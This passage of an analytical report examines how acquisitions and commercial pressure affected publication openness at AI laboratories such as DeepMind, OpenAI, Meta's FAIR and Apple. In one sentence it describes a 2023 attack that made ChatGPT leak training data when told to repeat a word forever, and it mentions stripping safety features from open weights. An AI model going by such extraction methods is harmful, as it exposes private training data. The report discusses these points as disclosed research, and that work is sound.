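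Covariant is different because of Abbeel's laboratory at Berkeley and the form of its deal with Amazon. Google bought DNNresearch outright, so the museum needed Google's permission to release AlexNet. Amazon has only a licence, so Covariant should be able to release its older work without asking, provided someone still there has the time and wants to do it. But Amazon can decide what Abbeel and the others it hired publish about their new work, so a licence-and-hire deal may have much the same effect on future papers as a purchase.

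| Company | Deal | University link | What happened to openness |
|---|---|---|---|
| DNNresearch | Google bought it in 2013 for $44 million | Hinton and two of his students at Toronto | Papers and new code continued. Google kept its data private, and the original AlexNet code came out only in 2025. |
| Whetlab | Twitter bought it in 2015 | Founders at Harvard, at Sherbrooke and in Toronto | Hard to trace, because there was no single laboratory. |
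| Inflection, Adept and Character.AI | Microsoft, Amazon and Google made licence-and-hire deals in 2024 | Founders mainly from large AI companies | Little bearing on academic habits. |
| Covariant | Amazon took a licence and hired about a quarter of the staff in 2024 | Abbeel's laboratory at Berkeley | Covariant can still release its own work, but Amazon employs some of the key people. |
| Poolside | Nvidia made a $6bn deal in 2026 and offered jobs to 109 staff | Did not come out of a university laboratory | Little bearing on academic habits. |

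### The limits of these cases

Of these deals, only the DNNresearch acquisition has a detailed public record, largely because the company's founders became famous. A museum wanted the AlexNet code because it had changed the field. Interviewers asked Hinton about Google because he was a Nobel laureate warning about AI, and Sutskever's pay came up in court because he had helped to found OpenAI. If a company bought an obscure university start-up and quietly stopped its staff from publishing, there would probably be no auction documents, interviews or testimony to show it.

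Fame also affects how companies treat the researchers they acquire. Hinton recalled that Google more or less told him he could do what he liked. A less celebrated professor with only one bidder might not get the same terms. The DNNresearch case shows that a company can buy a university start-up and let its founders keep publishing, but not how often this happens.

A bigger difficulty is that nobody knows what the three would have published if they had stayed in Toronto. Krizhevsky might have released the AlexNet code in 2013. But Hinton could not have run experiments on 100 million Google images, so some of the distillation paper would not exist. Sutskever might have gone to OpenAI straight from the university. Even the students who stayed in Hinton's group are a poor comparison, since Google was helping to pay for their research too.

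## Case history: DeepMind under Google, 2014 to 2026

Google has owned DeepMind for almost thirteen years. In some years the laboratory freely released work that changed other sciences, and in others it stopped its staff from publishing. A change of owner can't explain the difference, so DeepMind is a better test than DNNresearch of how an acquisition affects openness, although DeepMind was already quite secretive when Google bought it.

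### A secretive start-up

Demis Hassabis, Shane Legg and Mustafa Suleyman founded DeepMind in London in 2010. Hassabis had worked in video games for years before taking a PhD in cognitive neuroscience at University College London and doing postdoctoral research, according to O'Reilly's *Chapter 8. DEMIS HASSABIS*. Legg had earned his doctorate in Switzerland, where he belonged to Jürgen Schmidhuber's research group. USI's *Google acquires artificial intelligence start-up for 500 million dollars* (2014), an announcement from Legg's old university, named three more former members of that group at DeepMind, so four of the company's people came from a university group that nobody had acquired.

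DeepMind published little and sold nothing in its first three years. Its founders did not bring the habits of a university department with them. A *Book Review* of *The Infinity Machine*, Sebastian Mallaby's biography of Hassabis, describes DeepMind hiring Europe's best researchers "under the radar". Its early money was £2 million from investors, including £1.4 million from Peter Thiel, according to *DeepMind and Google*, a history of the two companies' struggle for control.

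The paper that made its name, *Playing Atari with Deep Reinforcement Learning*, came out in December 2013. It described a neural network that learned to play seven old video games from nothing but the picture on the screen and the score. For each situation *s* and each possible move *a*, the network estimated *Q*(*s*, *a*), the total score it could expect from then on. After each move it shifted that estimate towards a target:

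target = *r* + *γ* max *Q*(*s*′, *a*′)

Here *r* is the number of points the move won, *s*′ is the new situation, and the maximum is the network's estimate for the best next move. The factor *γ* is slightly below 1, so later points count for a little less. If a move wins 1 point, the best next move is estimated at 10, and *γ* is 0.99, the target is 10.9. If the network's estimate for the move was 8, training raises that estimate. The system also stored its past moves and trained on random samples of them, because consecutive moments in a game are so alike that learning from them in order works badly.

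The network beat earlier methods on six of the seven games and a human expert on three, although the bank LGT later told its readers that it "aced every game". Other researchers could test the method on the same games because a University of Alberta group had already released the software for running them, but DeepMind did not release its own code. Just before its sale, DeepMind was less open than Hinton's group had been, since Krizhevsky had at least put cuda-convnet online.

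### The price and the conditions

Google bought DeepMind on 26 January 2014. USI gave the price as about $500 million and *DeepMind and Google* as $600 million, while other reports ranged from $400 million to $650 million. Facebook had also wanted to buy the company. USI, citing analysts who spoke to the Financial Times, wrote that Google offered better terms. According to another account, Facebook ended the talks in 2013.

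Besides money, the founders asked to stay in London and keep some independence from Google, as the *Book Review* notes. They also asked for an ethics board and a promise that Google would not use their technology for military purposes. According to a *Book review* of the same biography on the forum LessWrong, Suleyman was the most eager of DeepMind's leaders to press Google for the board.

None of the reported conditions gave researchers a right to publish. The founders bargained over who would control a very powerful AI and what it could be used for, and they seem to have assumed that researchers would keep publishing.

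The London condition has held up better than the others. When Hassabis wrote to staff in August 2026, he was still based in London and the laboratory had new offices there, but the person taking over DeepMind's daily operations worked in California.

Google and DeepMind would not say who sat on the ethics board, and journalists later found evidence of only one meeting, in 2015. Nobody has said publicly that the board ever overruled Google.

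Google widened the military promise in 2018 by pledging not to build AI for weapons or for surveillance that violates international norms. It dropped that pledge in February 2025. *How stalled models, missed deadlines, and staff burnout led to the unraveling* (Nolan, 2026) reports that in April 2026 Google signed a deal letting the US Department of Defense use its Gemini models on classified networks for any lawful government purpose. More than 580 employees, including senior DeepMind researchers, asked Google to reconsider, and some London staff began trying to form a union. Google has never published the terms of the 2014 sale, so outsiders can't tell whether the Defense Department deal breaks them.

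DeepMind's founders soon wanted more independence from Google. Axios' *How Google DeepMind is winning the AI financing race* (2026), which draws on Mallaby's book, reports that Hassabis and Suleyman persuaded the investor Reid Hoffman to pledge $1 billion towards separating DeepMind from Google. Lawyers and bankers pressed Google for three years to agree to the separation, but Google refused.

### Releases from 2015 to 2022

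DeepMind's first big release under Google was more open than its last one as a start-up. In February 2015 *Nature* published a paper on an improved version of the Atari system, tested on 49 games, and this time DeepMind put the code online for non-commercial use.

By then Google had bought two more companies for DeepMind, both Oxford spin-outs. Dark Blue Labs worked on language and Vision Factory on images, and three of the professors involved kept part-time posts at the university. These purchases were closer to acquisitions of university groups than the purchase of DeepMind itself was. Two members of Vision Factory, Karen Simonyan and Andrew Zisserman, had recently released the weights of VGG, an Oxford image-recognition network that became a standard tool.

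Their releases after the sale varied by project. In 2017 Zisserman and a DeepMind colleague published a network for recognising actions in video, together with its code and weights. Simonyan helped build WaveNet, which generates speech. DeepMind published a paper and sound samples in 2016 but kept the code and weights private, and a year later Google put WaveNet into its voice assistant. Two projects are too few to establish a pattern, but the economic theory predicts this difference, because Google had an obvious product for artificial voices and none for action recognition.

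AlphaGo shows how much a laboratory can give away without releasing code. It beat a professional player of the board game Go in October 2015, and *Nature* published the method the following January. One network learned from 160,000 games between strong human players to suggest promising moves. Another learned to estimate who would win from a given position. A search then tried out possible continuations, each time following the move with the highest value of

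*Q*(*s*, *a*) + *u*(*s*, *a*), where *u*(*s*, *a*) is proportional to *P*(*s*, *a*) / (1 + *N*(*s*, *a*))

*P* is the first network's rating of the move, *N* is the number of times the search has tried it, and *Q* is the average result of those tries. Early on, the search follows *P*. As *N* grows, the bonus *u* shrinks, and *Q* matters more than *P*.

A competent programmer could build a Go program from the paper, but training it to champion level took far more computing power than most universities had. Outsiders with enough computing power could recreate the system from DeepMind's papers. Facebook's researchers reproduced a later version using about 2,000 graphics chips. Facebook then released its code and weights, as did a project in which thousands of volunteers pooled their home computers to build a similar program.

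AlphaFold 2, which predicts a protein's three-dimensional shape from its chemical sequence, is the best evidence that Google allowed real openness. It won an international contest by a wide margin in late 2020. In July 2021 DeepMind published the method in *Nature* and released the code. That year it also launched a free database of predictions with the European Bioinformatics Institute, which later grew to more than 200 million structures (字母榜, *哈萨比斯过河拆桥*, 2026). DeepMind at first released the model's weights for non-commercial use only, but lifted that restriction in January 2022.

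Even this release was incomplete. DeepMind supplied the code for running AlphaFold 2 but not for training it, so a group at Columbia University wrote and published its own training code. The release also came after a delay of more than seven months, during which biologists had only an outline of the method. A university group in Seattle used the outline to build a rival program and published its paper on the same day as DeepMind. Some scientists suspected that the rival program had prompted DeepMind to publish sooner. If so, competition made the laboratory more open, because keeping its method secret would have protected very little once a university was about to release a similar program for free.

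Google paid for all this. DeepMind lost £477 million in 2019, and in that year's accounts another Google company wrote off £1.1 billion that DeepMind owed it. Axios credits Google's cash with letting DeepMind's scientists do open-ended research without worrying much about revenue. Under the theory of Aghion and colleagues, a company wouldn't normally pay for such research and would leave scientists alone only while a product was far off. Google paid for the research and left the scientists alone for years, perhaps because the Go matches and the protein work made Google look like the world leader in AI.

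One of the last big disclosures was also one of the most useful to rivals. A company that trains a language model has to divide its computing between making the model bigger and giving it more text. In March 2022 Jordan Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind published the results of training more than 400 models, with a formula that fitted them:

*L* = 1.69 + 406.4/*N*^0.34 + 410.7/*D*^0.28

*L* measures how badly the model predicts text, *N* is the number of weights in the model, and *D* is the number of tokens (words and parts of words) in its training text. Training takes about 6*ND* arithmetic operations. DeepMind's earlier model Gopher had 280 billion weights and was trained on 300 billion tokens, so the formula gives an *L* of about 1.99. Training a model a quarter of the size on 1.4 trillion tokens takes roughly the same computing, and its predicted *L* is about 1.94. DeepMind built the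 smaller model, Chinchilla, and found that it beat Gopher on most tests.

DeepMind published the Chinchilla scaling formula eight months before ChatGPT came out, and any competitor could use it immediately to get a better model for the same money. DeepMind did not release Chinchilla's weights or training text, but the formula was probably worth more to a well-funded rival than the weights were.

### ChatGPT and the merger with Google Brain

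OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, and Google declared a "code red" because it feared for its search business. The LessWrong *Book review* quotes Mallaby's view that the incentives for caution crumbled once consumers embraced ChatGPT. Five months later, Hassabis told Mallaby, "This is wartime."

Google tightened its publication policy before it reorganised anything. In February 2023, the Washington Post later reported, Google's head of AI, Jeff Dean, told research staff that the company would now share papers only after turning the work into products. Dean had co-founded Google Brain, the company's other large AI laboratory, which Google had built in-house from 2011 onwards. Hinton and his students had joined Brain when Google bought DNNresearch.

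In April 2023 Google merged Brain and DeepMind into one laboratory, Google DeepMind, with Hassabis in charge and Dean as chief scientist. The Verge Today's *Google ai deepmind brain merger* quotes Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, as expecting the combined group to "significantly accelerate our progress in AI". Hassabis told staff that the merger would get them to their goal faster. A new scientific committee would oversee the direction of research, according to BestHub's *Google Merges DeepMind and Google Brain into Google DeepMind*. Its chair was Koray Kavukcuoglu, who had co-written the Atari paper.

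Neither leader seems to have mentioned publishing. But a laboratory that has to build Google's main product has more reason to keep its research secret than one that develops Go-playing programs. Sifted, a news site about European start-ups, reported doubts about what the merger would mean for researchers whose work was further from commercial use.

### AlphaFold 3

In May 2024 *Nature* published a paper on AlphaFold 3, which can predict how proteins interact with DNA, RNA and potential drugs. DeepMind did not release the code but offered a free website, which limited the number of predictions a day and did not let users try out most new drug molecules. Hundreds of scientists signed a letter of protest, partly because *Nature* normally expects authors to supply the code needed to check a result. DeepMind then promised to release the code within six months, and did so in November 2024. Academics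 could download the code and apply for the weights, but neither was available for commercial use.

The restrictions on AlphaFold 3 probably had more to do with Isomorphic Labs than with rivalry with OpenAI, since ChatGPT doesn't predict protein structures. Google's parent, Alphabet, set up Isomorphic in 2021 as a drug-discovery company to build on AlphaFold. Isomorphic helped develop AlphaFold 3, and the restrictions applied to the drug companies it competes with.

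DeepMind had also consulted biosecurity experts, and making people apply for the weights would be a sensible precaution against misuse. A ban on commercial use would not be, because it keeps out pharmaceutical companies but not a dangerous person at a university. The restrictions also protected Isomorphic only briefly, because within days of the November release a group at MIT published a similar model that anyone could use, including companies.

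| Release | What outsiders got | What DeepMind kept |
|---|---|---|
| Atari system, December 2013 (before the sale) | Paper | Code |
| Improved Atari system, February 2015 | Paper, and code for non-commercial use | Commercial rights to the code |
| AlphaGo, January 2016 | Detailed paper | Code and weights |
| WaveNet, September 2016 | Paper and sound samples | Code and weights |
| AlphaFold 2, July 2021 | Paper, code for running it, weights and a free database | Training code, and commercial use of the weights until 2022 |
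| Chinchilla, March 2022 | Paper with the formula | Weights and training text |
| AlphaFold 3, May 2024 | Paper and a limited website, then code and weights for academics | Commercial use |

### The publication rules of 2025

On 1 April 2025 the Financial Times reported how DeepMind now decided what its staff could publish. Its sources were seven current and former research scientists, according to The Next Web's *DeepMind’s new research restrictions threaten AI innovation, warns Iris.ai CEO* (2025). They described stricter vetting and more bureaucracy, and said the aim was to protect the company's lead.

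The clearest rule was a six-month embargo on "strategic" papers about generative AI, the kind that produces text or images. Márquez, in *A Google Innovation Was Crucial for the GPT Models*, quotes a current researcher who could not imagine Google releasing the 2017 transformer paper today. Google's rivals built their chatbots on that design, so it is easy to see why management would regret it. (The paper came from Brain and another Google team, not from DeepMind.)

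DeepMind never published some of its papers. ITdaily's *Gemini Above All* lists papers with sensitive information about the Gemini models or comparisons that made Gemini look bad. Sherwood News' *Google's DeepMind is withholding AI research for competitive advantage* adds research on weaknesses in OpenAI's models.

An embargo only delays papers, but blocking unfavourable comparisons makes the published ones misleading. If a laboratory publishes comparisons only when its own model does well, readers can't correct for the missing ones. The economic models don't cover this case either. A rival learns nothing technical from a paper showing that Gemini is bad at something, so the company must be protecting its reputation.

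The most contested example was a paper on a weakness in ChatGPT, which the newspaper's sources said DeepMind had blocked for fear of looking hostile to OpenAI. Someone close to the company denied that it blocked papers on security flaws, saying it published them after giving the affected company time to fix the problem. DeepMind had done this in November 2023, when its researchers and several universities showed that ChatGPT would leak pieces of its training data if asked to repeat one word forever. They had warned OpenAI in advance. Without seeing the disputed paper, outsiders can't tell whether DeepMind had become stricter by 2025 or objected to the paper for another reason.

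DeepMind replied that it still published hundreds of papers a year, according to *Shifting Tides*, a summary of the story on joshuaberkowitz.us. That is probably true, and it is consistent with everything the seven scientists said. A laboratory could publish hundreds of papers on biology, robotics and mathematics while holding back the twenty that competitors most wanted to read. DeepMind's reply would have been more informative if it had given the number of papers by year and subject, or said how many it had refused to publish.

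ITdaily reports that DeepMind acknowledged a change of policy, so the dispute is over how often it blocks papers and why. The account comes from seven anonymous sources, a small number for a laboratory with thousands of staff, and those who had left may have had grievances. ITdaily traces the change to the 2023 merger and adds that teams working on Gemini products get more resources than research teams. One scientist called being unable to publish a "career killer", and it was the direct reason some staff left.

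Some people think AI laboratories should publish less. The essay *hooray for stepping out of the limelight* praises DeepMind for avoiding hype and for probably withholding some of its research, arguing that publishing it speeds up a race that could kill everyone. An embargo on new training methods might slow that race for six months, but hiding Gemini's poor results would not. Hiding a flaw in a competitor's product could make people less safe.

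Google was also slow to disclose facts about its products, and publishing research papers could not make up for that. A week after the Financial Times story, Nolan and Kahn (2025) reported in *Google's latest AI model is missing a key safety report* that Google had released Gemini 2.5 Pro without the safety document it had apparently promised to the US government and at several international summits.

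### The reorganisation of 2026

Hassabis stopped running DeepMind day to day in August 2026. In *The next chapter of our AI momentum*, Pichai and Hassabis told staff that Hassabis would become the laboratory's chair and Alphabet's chief scientist, and would continue to lead Isomorphic. Kavukcuoglu took over as senior vice president. He now reports directly to Pichai and is responsible for the Gemini models, the Gemini app, and research on the most advanced AI. Dean left to start his own company, with Google as an investor.

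The laboratory no longer has a chief executive. Three of its engineers told Nolan that Google was partly absorbing the laboratory and shifting power from London to California. One called the change a "small step, but gradually continuing the trend". A Google spokesperson disputed this, saying DeepMind would keep separate leadership and research autonomy. Google also moved its 90-person responsibility team out of DeepMind, according to Blueprint for Free Speech's *Google shakeup sparks fears over AI safety*.

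The engineers are probably right about the trend, but it began earlier under Hassabis, a founder, who was in charge when the 2025 publication rules came in. Months before the reorganisation, Fortune (2026) reported that he was calling the laboratory Google's "engine room", and he proudly repeated the phrase in his message to staff. Kavukcuoglu is also an insider, who has spent 13 years at DeepMind and led the work on the Atari system and WaveNet. Both are research scientists who published a great deal when they were free to, and the restrictions came in under their leadership.

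A week before the reorganisation, the Financial Times had reported the end of the AlphaFold team. According to a Chinese account, 凤凰网科技's *专注Gemini 谷歌解散AI系统AlphaFold团队* (2026), most of the original authors had moved to other teams over the previous year, and nearly a quarter of those who had worked full-time at DeepMind had left the company. Some had gone to projects based on Gemini, others to enzyme design, nuclear fusion or genomics, and a few to Isomorphic. John Jumper, who shared a Nobel prize with Hassabis for AlphaFold, had joined a team trying to improve Google's coding models. In June he announced that he was leaving for Anthropic, and two AlphaFold colleagues went too.

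Google gave two somewhat different answers. Pushmeet Kohli, who leads its scientific work, told the newspaper that for nine years the strategy had been to organise each project around one great scientific problem. The new aim was to build systems, powered by Gemini, that help scientists in general and eventually automate part of their work. But 爱范儿's *AI加速了科学，也在掏空大学* (2026) reports that he responded to the story by saying the science team had not changed direction and had only widened its work. Both statements can be true if he meant that the team was studying the same subjects with a new method. The change in method matters for openness because outsiders could download AlphaFold 2 and run it themselves, whereas a tool that depends on Gemini works only as long as Google gives them access to Gemini.

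Biologists outside the company were fairly relaxed about the breakup. Randolph, in *Why Google DeepMind broke up the AlphaFold team*, quotes John Moult, who co-founded the contest that AlphaFold won, calling the decision "not surprising" because DeepMind had done what it set out to do. The database and the prediction website are still available, and other groups have reproduced and extended much of the work. DeepMind told Randolph that many of the moves had happened more than a year before. The company still releases scientific work. Fortune reported that in September 2026 DeepMind published predictions of the effect of all 9 billion possible single-letter changes to the human genome.

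The departures for Anthropic are evidence against the idea that people leave DeepMind to publish, since Anthropic also keeps its best models' weights secret. The employees who spoke to Nolan gave other reasons, including frustration at falling behind and the chance to own shares in a company about to go public. Researchers evidently had plenty of bargaining power in 2026, but many seem to have used it to get richer or to work on better models. The theory's prediction that scarce researchers can protect openness depends on their still wanting to.

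DeepMind's staff did object to limits on what they could say outside their papers. In November 2026, employees in London complained about what *Google Staffers Say They're Being Silenced From Telling the Public the Truth* (Wilkins, 2026) calls a legally binding censorship regime. Their contracts banned criticism of the company for life. Google answered that it does not apply the ban to former employees and has already removed it from new contracts, according to Radar Digital's *Google DeepMind* (2026), but the older contracts still contain it. Hinton censored himself at Google out of loyalty, while these employees also have to worry about a contract clause, whether or not Google would ever enforce it.

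Not all of the recent secrecy looks commercial. In September 2026 Google withheld its most powerful model, Gemini 4 Argon, from the public for the time being, citing safety (AFP, *Google restricts access to new AI model over safety concerns*, 2026). Google was behind its competitors and had missed several deadlines that year, so the decision must have cost it sales. That makes the safety explanation more believable than it would be for an embargoed paper.

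### Did Google close the laboratory?

On one reading, DeepMind became secretive because Google owned it. Google refused to let it become independent, gave it a commercial product to build, and had a search business to defend. Alphabet also owned the drug company that stood to gain from the limits on AlphaFold 3. Without the sale, DeepMind would not have had these reasons to keep secrets.

The timing does not fit this view well, because DeepMind released far more in its first nine years under Google than it had as a start-up. Brain is stronger evidence against it, because Google built that laboratory itself and still imposed the stricter policy there too, within three months of ChatGPT's release. If the purchase had been the main cause, DeepMind should have closed earlier than Brain or by more, and there is no sign that it did. The comparison can show that being bought made little difference,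 but it can't rule out an effect of Google's ownership, because Google owned both laboratories.

An independent DeepMind would also have needed funding. Hoffman's $1 billion would have covered less than two years of losses at the 2019 rate, and those losses would have been larger without the other Google companies that provided most of DeepMind's income. It would soon have had to sell products or find a new backer with commercial aims, as OpenAI did. By 2023 it might have been as secretive as it was under Google, and without Google's money it might never have built AlphaFold.

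The opposite reading, that Google paid for nine unusually open years until competition ended them, fits the dates much better but overstates Google's generosity. DeepMind withheld WaveNet's code in 2016, before the race over chatbots, and restricted AlphaFold 3 in a field where OpenAI was hardly a rival. In both cases a Google or Alphabet business was ready to use the result. Closeness to a product explains both these exceptions and the general tightening. Before ChatGPT, most of DeepMind's research was far from anything Google sold. Afterwards, almost any advance in language models was worth money immediately, so a policy that had affected a few projects now affected much of the laboratory.

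The purchase still mattered because it gave Google the power to change DeepMind's publication policy. When Google's interests changed in 2023, it could restrict publication without breaking any publicly known promise, and researchers who objected could only argue or resign.

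## Comparison cases: laboratories that were never bought

Google gained control over DeepMind's publications by buying the company, but a company can get the same control by building its own laboratory. Meta, Apple and several Chinese companies did this, while OpenAI began as a non-profit with no owner. If AI laboratories become secretive because they are bought, these laboratories should have stayed more open than DeepMind.

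### OpenAI's plan to become less open

Sam Altman, Elon Musk and a group of researchers founded OpenAI in December 2015. In the founding announcement, which the Future of Life Institute reprinted, they promised that researchers would be "strongly encouraged to publish their work", whether as papers, blog posts or code. In an early mission statement, written when it had 60 full-time staff, OpenAI added that it would not keep information private for private benefit, but that it expected to need formal procedures, in the long term, for withholding technology that raised safety concerns.

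Ilya Sutskever, an OpenAI founder who had just left Google, privately expected to share less for other reasons too. He told Musk in a 2016 email that it would "make sense to start being less open" as they got closer to building AI, and Musk replied "Yup". OpenAI released the exchange in 2024 in response to a lawsuit in which Musk accused it of becoming a closed subsidiary of Microsoft (Fortune, 2024). The main text of OpenAI's post omits the next clause, which VentureBeat includes, in which Sutskever said that sharing everything was the right strategy in the short and possibly medium term "for recruitment purposes".

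Sutskever was describing, as an employer, the recruitment benefit that Stern measured among biologists. He planned for OpenAI to publish while it needed to attract scientists, then publish less once its results were valuable. He wrote this weeks after the founding, when OpenAI had no product, no shareholders and no prospect of a sale.

OpenAI first held back a major model, GPT-2, in February 2019. The model could continue a prompt with several paragraphs of plausible prose, and OpenAI feared that people would use it for fake news, spam and impersonation. It published a paper on the design but released the weights in stages, starting with a version less than a tenth of the full size. Larger versions followed in May and August, and the full model, with 1.5 billion weights, came out in November, after OpenAI had found no strong evidence of misuse. By then two graduate students at Brown University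 had released their own copy. The delay looks like an attempt to prevent misuse, since competitors could read about the design from the start and the restriction ended within nine months. Some researchers, however, dismissed it as a publicity stunt.

OpenAI's next restriction lasted. In 2019 it set up a profit-making company and took $1 billion from Microsoft. In 2020 it published a long, detailed paper on GPT-3, a model with 175 billion weights, but sold access to the model and never released the weights. OpenAI already had a product to sell, and the commercial race that followed ChatGPT can't have caused the restriction, because ChatGPT came out more than two years later.

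OpenAI stopped explaining how it built its best models when it released GPT-4 in March 2023. The technical report gave extensive test results but left out the model's size and architecture, the hardware, the amount of computing, the data and the training method. OpenAI cited both competition and safety. Sutskever told The Verge that month that safety was not yet as important a reason as competition. Outsiders had to guess at basic facts. *Who is leading in AI?* (Cottier, Besiroglu and Owen, 2023) used an estimate of 2 × 10²⁵ arithmetic operations for GPT-4's training, which would have made it the largest training run then known.

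In August 2025, OpenAI released the weights of two language models under a licence that lets anyone use and modify them (*Introducing gpt-oss*, 2025). They were its first open-weight language models since GPT-2, according to *The Re-Opening of OpenAI*, and the larger has 117 billion weights. The reasons were largely commercial. Willison (2025) quotes OpenAI's chief operating officer, Brad Lightcap, as saying that start-ups and developers wanted models they could adapt, run on their own machines and use without giving up control of their data. Two days after the release, OpenAI launched GPT-5, a stronger model whose weights it did not release.

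OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) still raised the worry about misuse, pointing out that the company can't withdraw a model once people have downloaded it. Before the release, OpenAI tried to make the larger model dangerous through further training and concluded that the result stayed below its threshold for high risk. A company that can run such a test can release weights selectively, so a general fear of misuse doesn't explain why it publishes so little about training.

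OpenAI also runs a blog for its alignment researchers, who study how to make AI systems do what people intend. In OpenAI's *Hello World*, the team described the blog as a lab notebook for ideas too early or too narrow for a full paper, including work that would otherwise have gone unpublished. Some research has therefore become easier to share, even though the company says almost nothing about how it trains its best models. But how freely staff can talk to outsiders came into dispute when OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers in October 2026.

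### After ChatGPT

By early 2024 other companies had become more secretive too. In *Tech companies go dark about AI advances. That's a problem for innovation*, an article for the news site Semafor, Albergotti (2024) recalled that for a decade companies had attracted academics with high pay and a promise that they could keep publishing. After ChatGPT, leading AI companies asked employees to keep their achievements secret and, in some cases, to stop publishing papers.

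Albergotti doesn't say which companies gave that last instruction or how many people received it. The most vivid evidence is a conversation with the chief executive of an unnamed major AI company, who reacted to a question about publishing discoveries as if it were crazy. Daniel Zhang of Stanford's institute for human-centred AI was more measured, telling Albergotti that big companies were still publishing a lot of papers, but that these were less likely to reveal how the most advanced models worked. DeepMind described its own publishing in much the same way in 2025.

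Anthropic, founded by former OpenAI employees in 2021 and never acquired, told Albergotti that it was committed to publishing all its safety research but held back findings about capabilities for competitive reasons. This policy resembles what the economic theory predicts, since a rival gains more from a better training method than from most safety research.

Albergotti called Meta the "lone outlier".

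### Meta's long exception

Facebook, as Meta was then called, had wanted to buy DeepMind, but in December 2013 it hired Yann LeCun of New York University to build a laboratory instead, which became known as FAIR. Google, which also wanted DeepMind, bought it at about the same time, so comparing the two laboratories is the closest this history comes to an experiment.

LeCun kept a part-time professorship at New York University, though Albergotti wrongly writes that he had left. Other leading members of FAIR held dual affiliations, including Rob Fergus at New York University and Joelle Pineau at McGill. Sherwood News describes the group as working like an academic laboratory inside Meta.

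For most of a decade FAIR was more open than DeepMind. It released PyTorch, a free program that many researchers at rival companies use to build neural networks. In 2022 it offered academics the weights of OPT, a language model about the size of GPT-3, and published the engineers' log of crashes and restarts during training. The first Llama language model followed in February 2023. FAIR's parent, Meta, gave the weights only to approved researchers, but someone leaked them within days. That July, Meta let most companies use Llama 2 free of charge but kept the model's training data private.

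Albergotti quotes one critic of releasing weights, the Berkeley researcher David Evan Harris, who argued that skilled attackers could download the models, disable their safety features and build their own versions. Meta released its weights despite that risk, while OpenAI and Google cited safety as their reason for withholding theirs, though all three had access to much the same evidence. Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, gave a better explanation of the difference in 2024, when he wrote that selling access to AI models was not Meta's business. Meta earned its money from advertising, so a free model cost it few sales and put pressure on competitors who charged for theirs.

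That changed in 2025. In April, Meta's Llama 4 disappointed users, and Zuckerberg began recruiting a new "superintelligence" team from rival companies at enormous expense. In July, he said Meta would have to be "careful about what we choose to open-source" because of the risks of superintelligence (Nolan, 2025).

That autumn, Meta added an extra review before FAIR could publish papers, according to The Information's *A Meta Change on Publishing Research Causes a Stir in Its AI Group*. It also pushed the group to work on products and spend less time sharing research that could help competitors. Two people confirmed the new review, and six described how members of FAIR felt about it. Nobody reported a blocked paper, so the evidence for a real loss of openness is weaker than at DeepMind. In October, Meta cut about 600 AI jobs, some of them at FAIR, according to PYMNTS's *LeCun's Exit Deals a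 Blow to Meta's AI Ambitions Amid Cost Pressures*.

LeCun told staff in November 2025 that he would leave at the end of the year to start a company, according to Bloomberg's *Meta AI Pioneer LeCun Announces Exit, Plans New Startup* (2025). In September, the publication rules had bothered him enough that he talked about resigning. But The Decoder's *Meta's Yann LeCun reportedly clashed with the company over new publication rules* gives another reason, the appointment of Shengjia Zhao as chief scientist of the superintelligence group. LeCun also thought that language models, Meta's main focus, were the wrong approach. His departure was therefore not simply a protest about openness.

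Meta released its next important model, Muse Spark, in April 2026 without the weights. It partly changed its mind in August, when it released the weights of Muse Glimmer, a group of small models that can run on a laptop (Nolan, 2026, *Meta embraces open-source AI models again*). Meta had made them by distilling the larger Muse Spark, using the method that Hinton and colleagues published at Google in 2015. With the release, Zuckerberg published a 6,500-word essay arguing that a handful of companies should not control powerful AI and that America needed open models to compete with China's. He promised that Meta would resume releasing some of its models openly (Mion, 2026, *Zuckerberg lays out vision to put superintelligent AI in everyone's hands*), which acknowledged that it had stopped and left it free to choose which models to release.

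So far, Meta has chosen to open its second-best models. Constantin (2026), in *Meta's new AI model edges closer to OpenAI and Anthropic*, reports that when Meta released Muse Spark 1.3 in September, it still planned to publish the weights of version 1.2 but had not decided about the new one. On 12 October it launched two stronger models, Muse Wonder and Muse Wonder Full. Fried (2026), in *Meta unveils new frontier-class AI models to compete with OpenAI, Anthropic*, reports that Meta would not say whether it would ever open them, although its AI chief, Alexandr Wang, insisted that the company was "still committed to open source".

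Three days later, Meta released the weights it had promised in the summer. Meta's *Introducing Muse Spark Open, The Most Capable US Open‑Weight Model to Date* (2026) describes a model with 816 billion weights, of which it uses 42 billion at a time. The model can run on two of Apple's most powerful desktop computers working together, so a university laboratory could run it. The licence allows many developers to use it free but limits commercial use. Meta said the model had extra safety training and met the company's thresholds for release.

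Safety may explain part of Meta's caution, but the timing suggests that money mattered more. Meta now sells developers access to its models and offers its best ones to subscribers. It became less open as it developed the kind of business that Zuckerberg had said it didn't have, even though FAIR had the same owner throughout. The model whose weights Meta released in October 2026 is also far more capable than any it had when Zuckerberg called for care in July 2025. If danger had been the main obstacle, that release would have been harder to justify than the ones Meta skipped.

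### Apple changes its rules

Apple, by contrast, became more open. Its AI researchers published almost nothing before 2016, and academics told Bloomberg in 2015 that this secrecy was making it hard for Apple to recruit. In October 2016 Apple hired Ruslan Salakhutdinov, a professor at Carnegie Mellon University and former student of Hinton's, to direct its AI research. Salakhutdinov kept the university post. At the field's main conference that December, he announced that Apple's researchers could now publish.

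The first paper appeared within weeks and won a best-paper award at a leading computer vision conference the following year. It showed how to make computer-generated images realistic enough to train a neural network on. It is unclear whether Salakhutdinov demanded the new policy or Apple had already decided on it to attract researchers like him. Either way, Apple needed academics and gave up some secrecy to get them, as the theory of recruitment predicts.

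Apple also bought university spin-outs, so it is not a pure case of hiring. In August 2016 it bought Turi, whose founder, Carlos Guestrin, was a professor at the University of Washington. Turi had sold software for building machine-learning applications. Although Apple is known for secrecy, in December 2017 it made this software more open by releasing a version, Turi Create, that anyone could use and modify.

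The change had limits. In 2024 Apple released OpenELM, a family of small language models trained only on public data, with weights, training code and training logs. It also published a technical report on the models behind its iPhone features, but did not release their weights. There is no sign that the academics who persuaded Apple to take part in research also persuaded it to give away its products.

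### Open models from China

The strongest open-weight models now come from Chinese companies. Meta therefore claims only to have the most capable one from the United States, and Nolan describes models from DeepSeek and Moonshot as getting uncomfortably close to the best American systems. DeepSeek, which grew out of a hedge fund, released R1, a model trained to reason through problems, in January 2025. It published the model's weights and a paper explaining the method, and let anyone use the model commercially.

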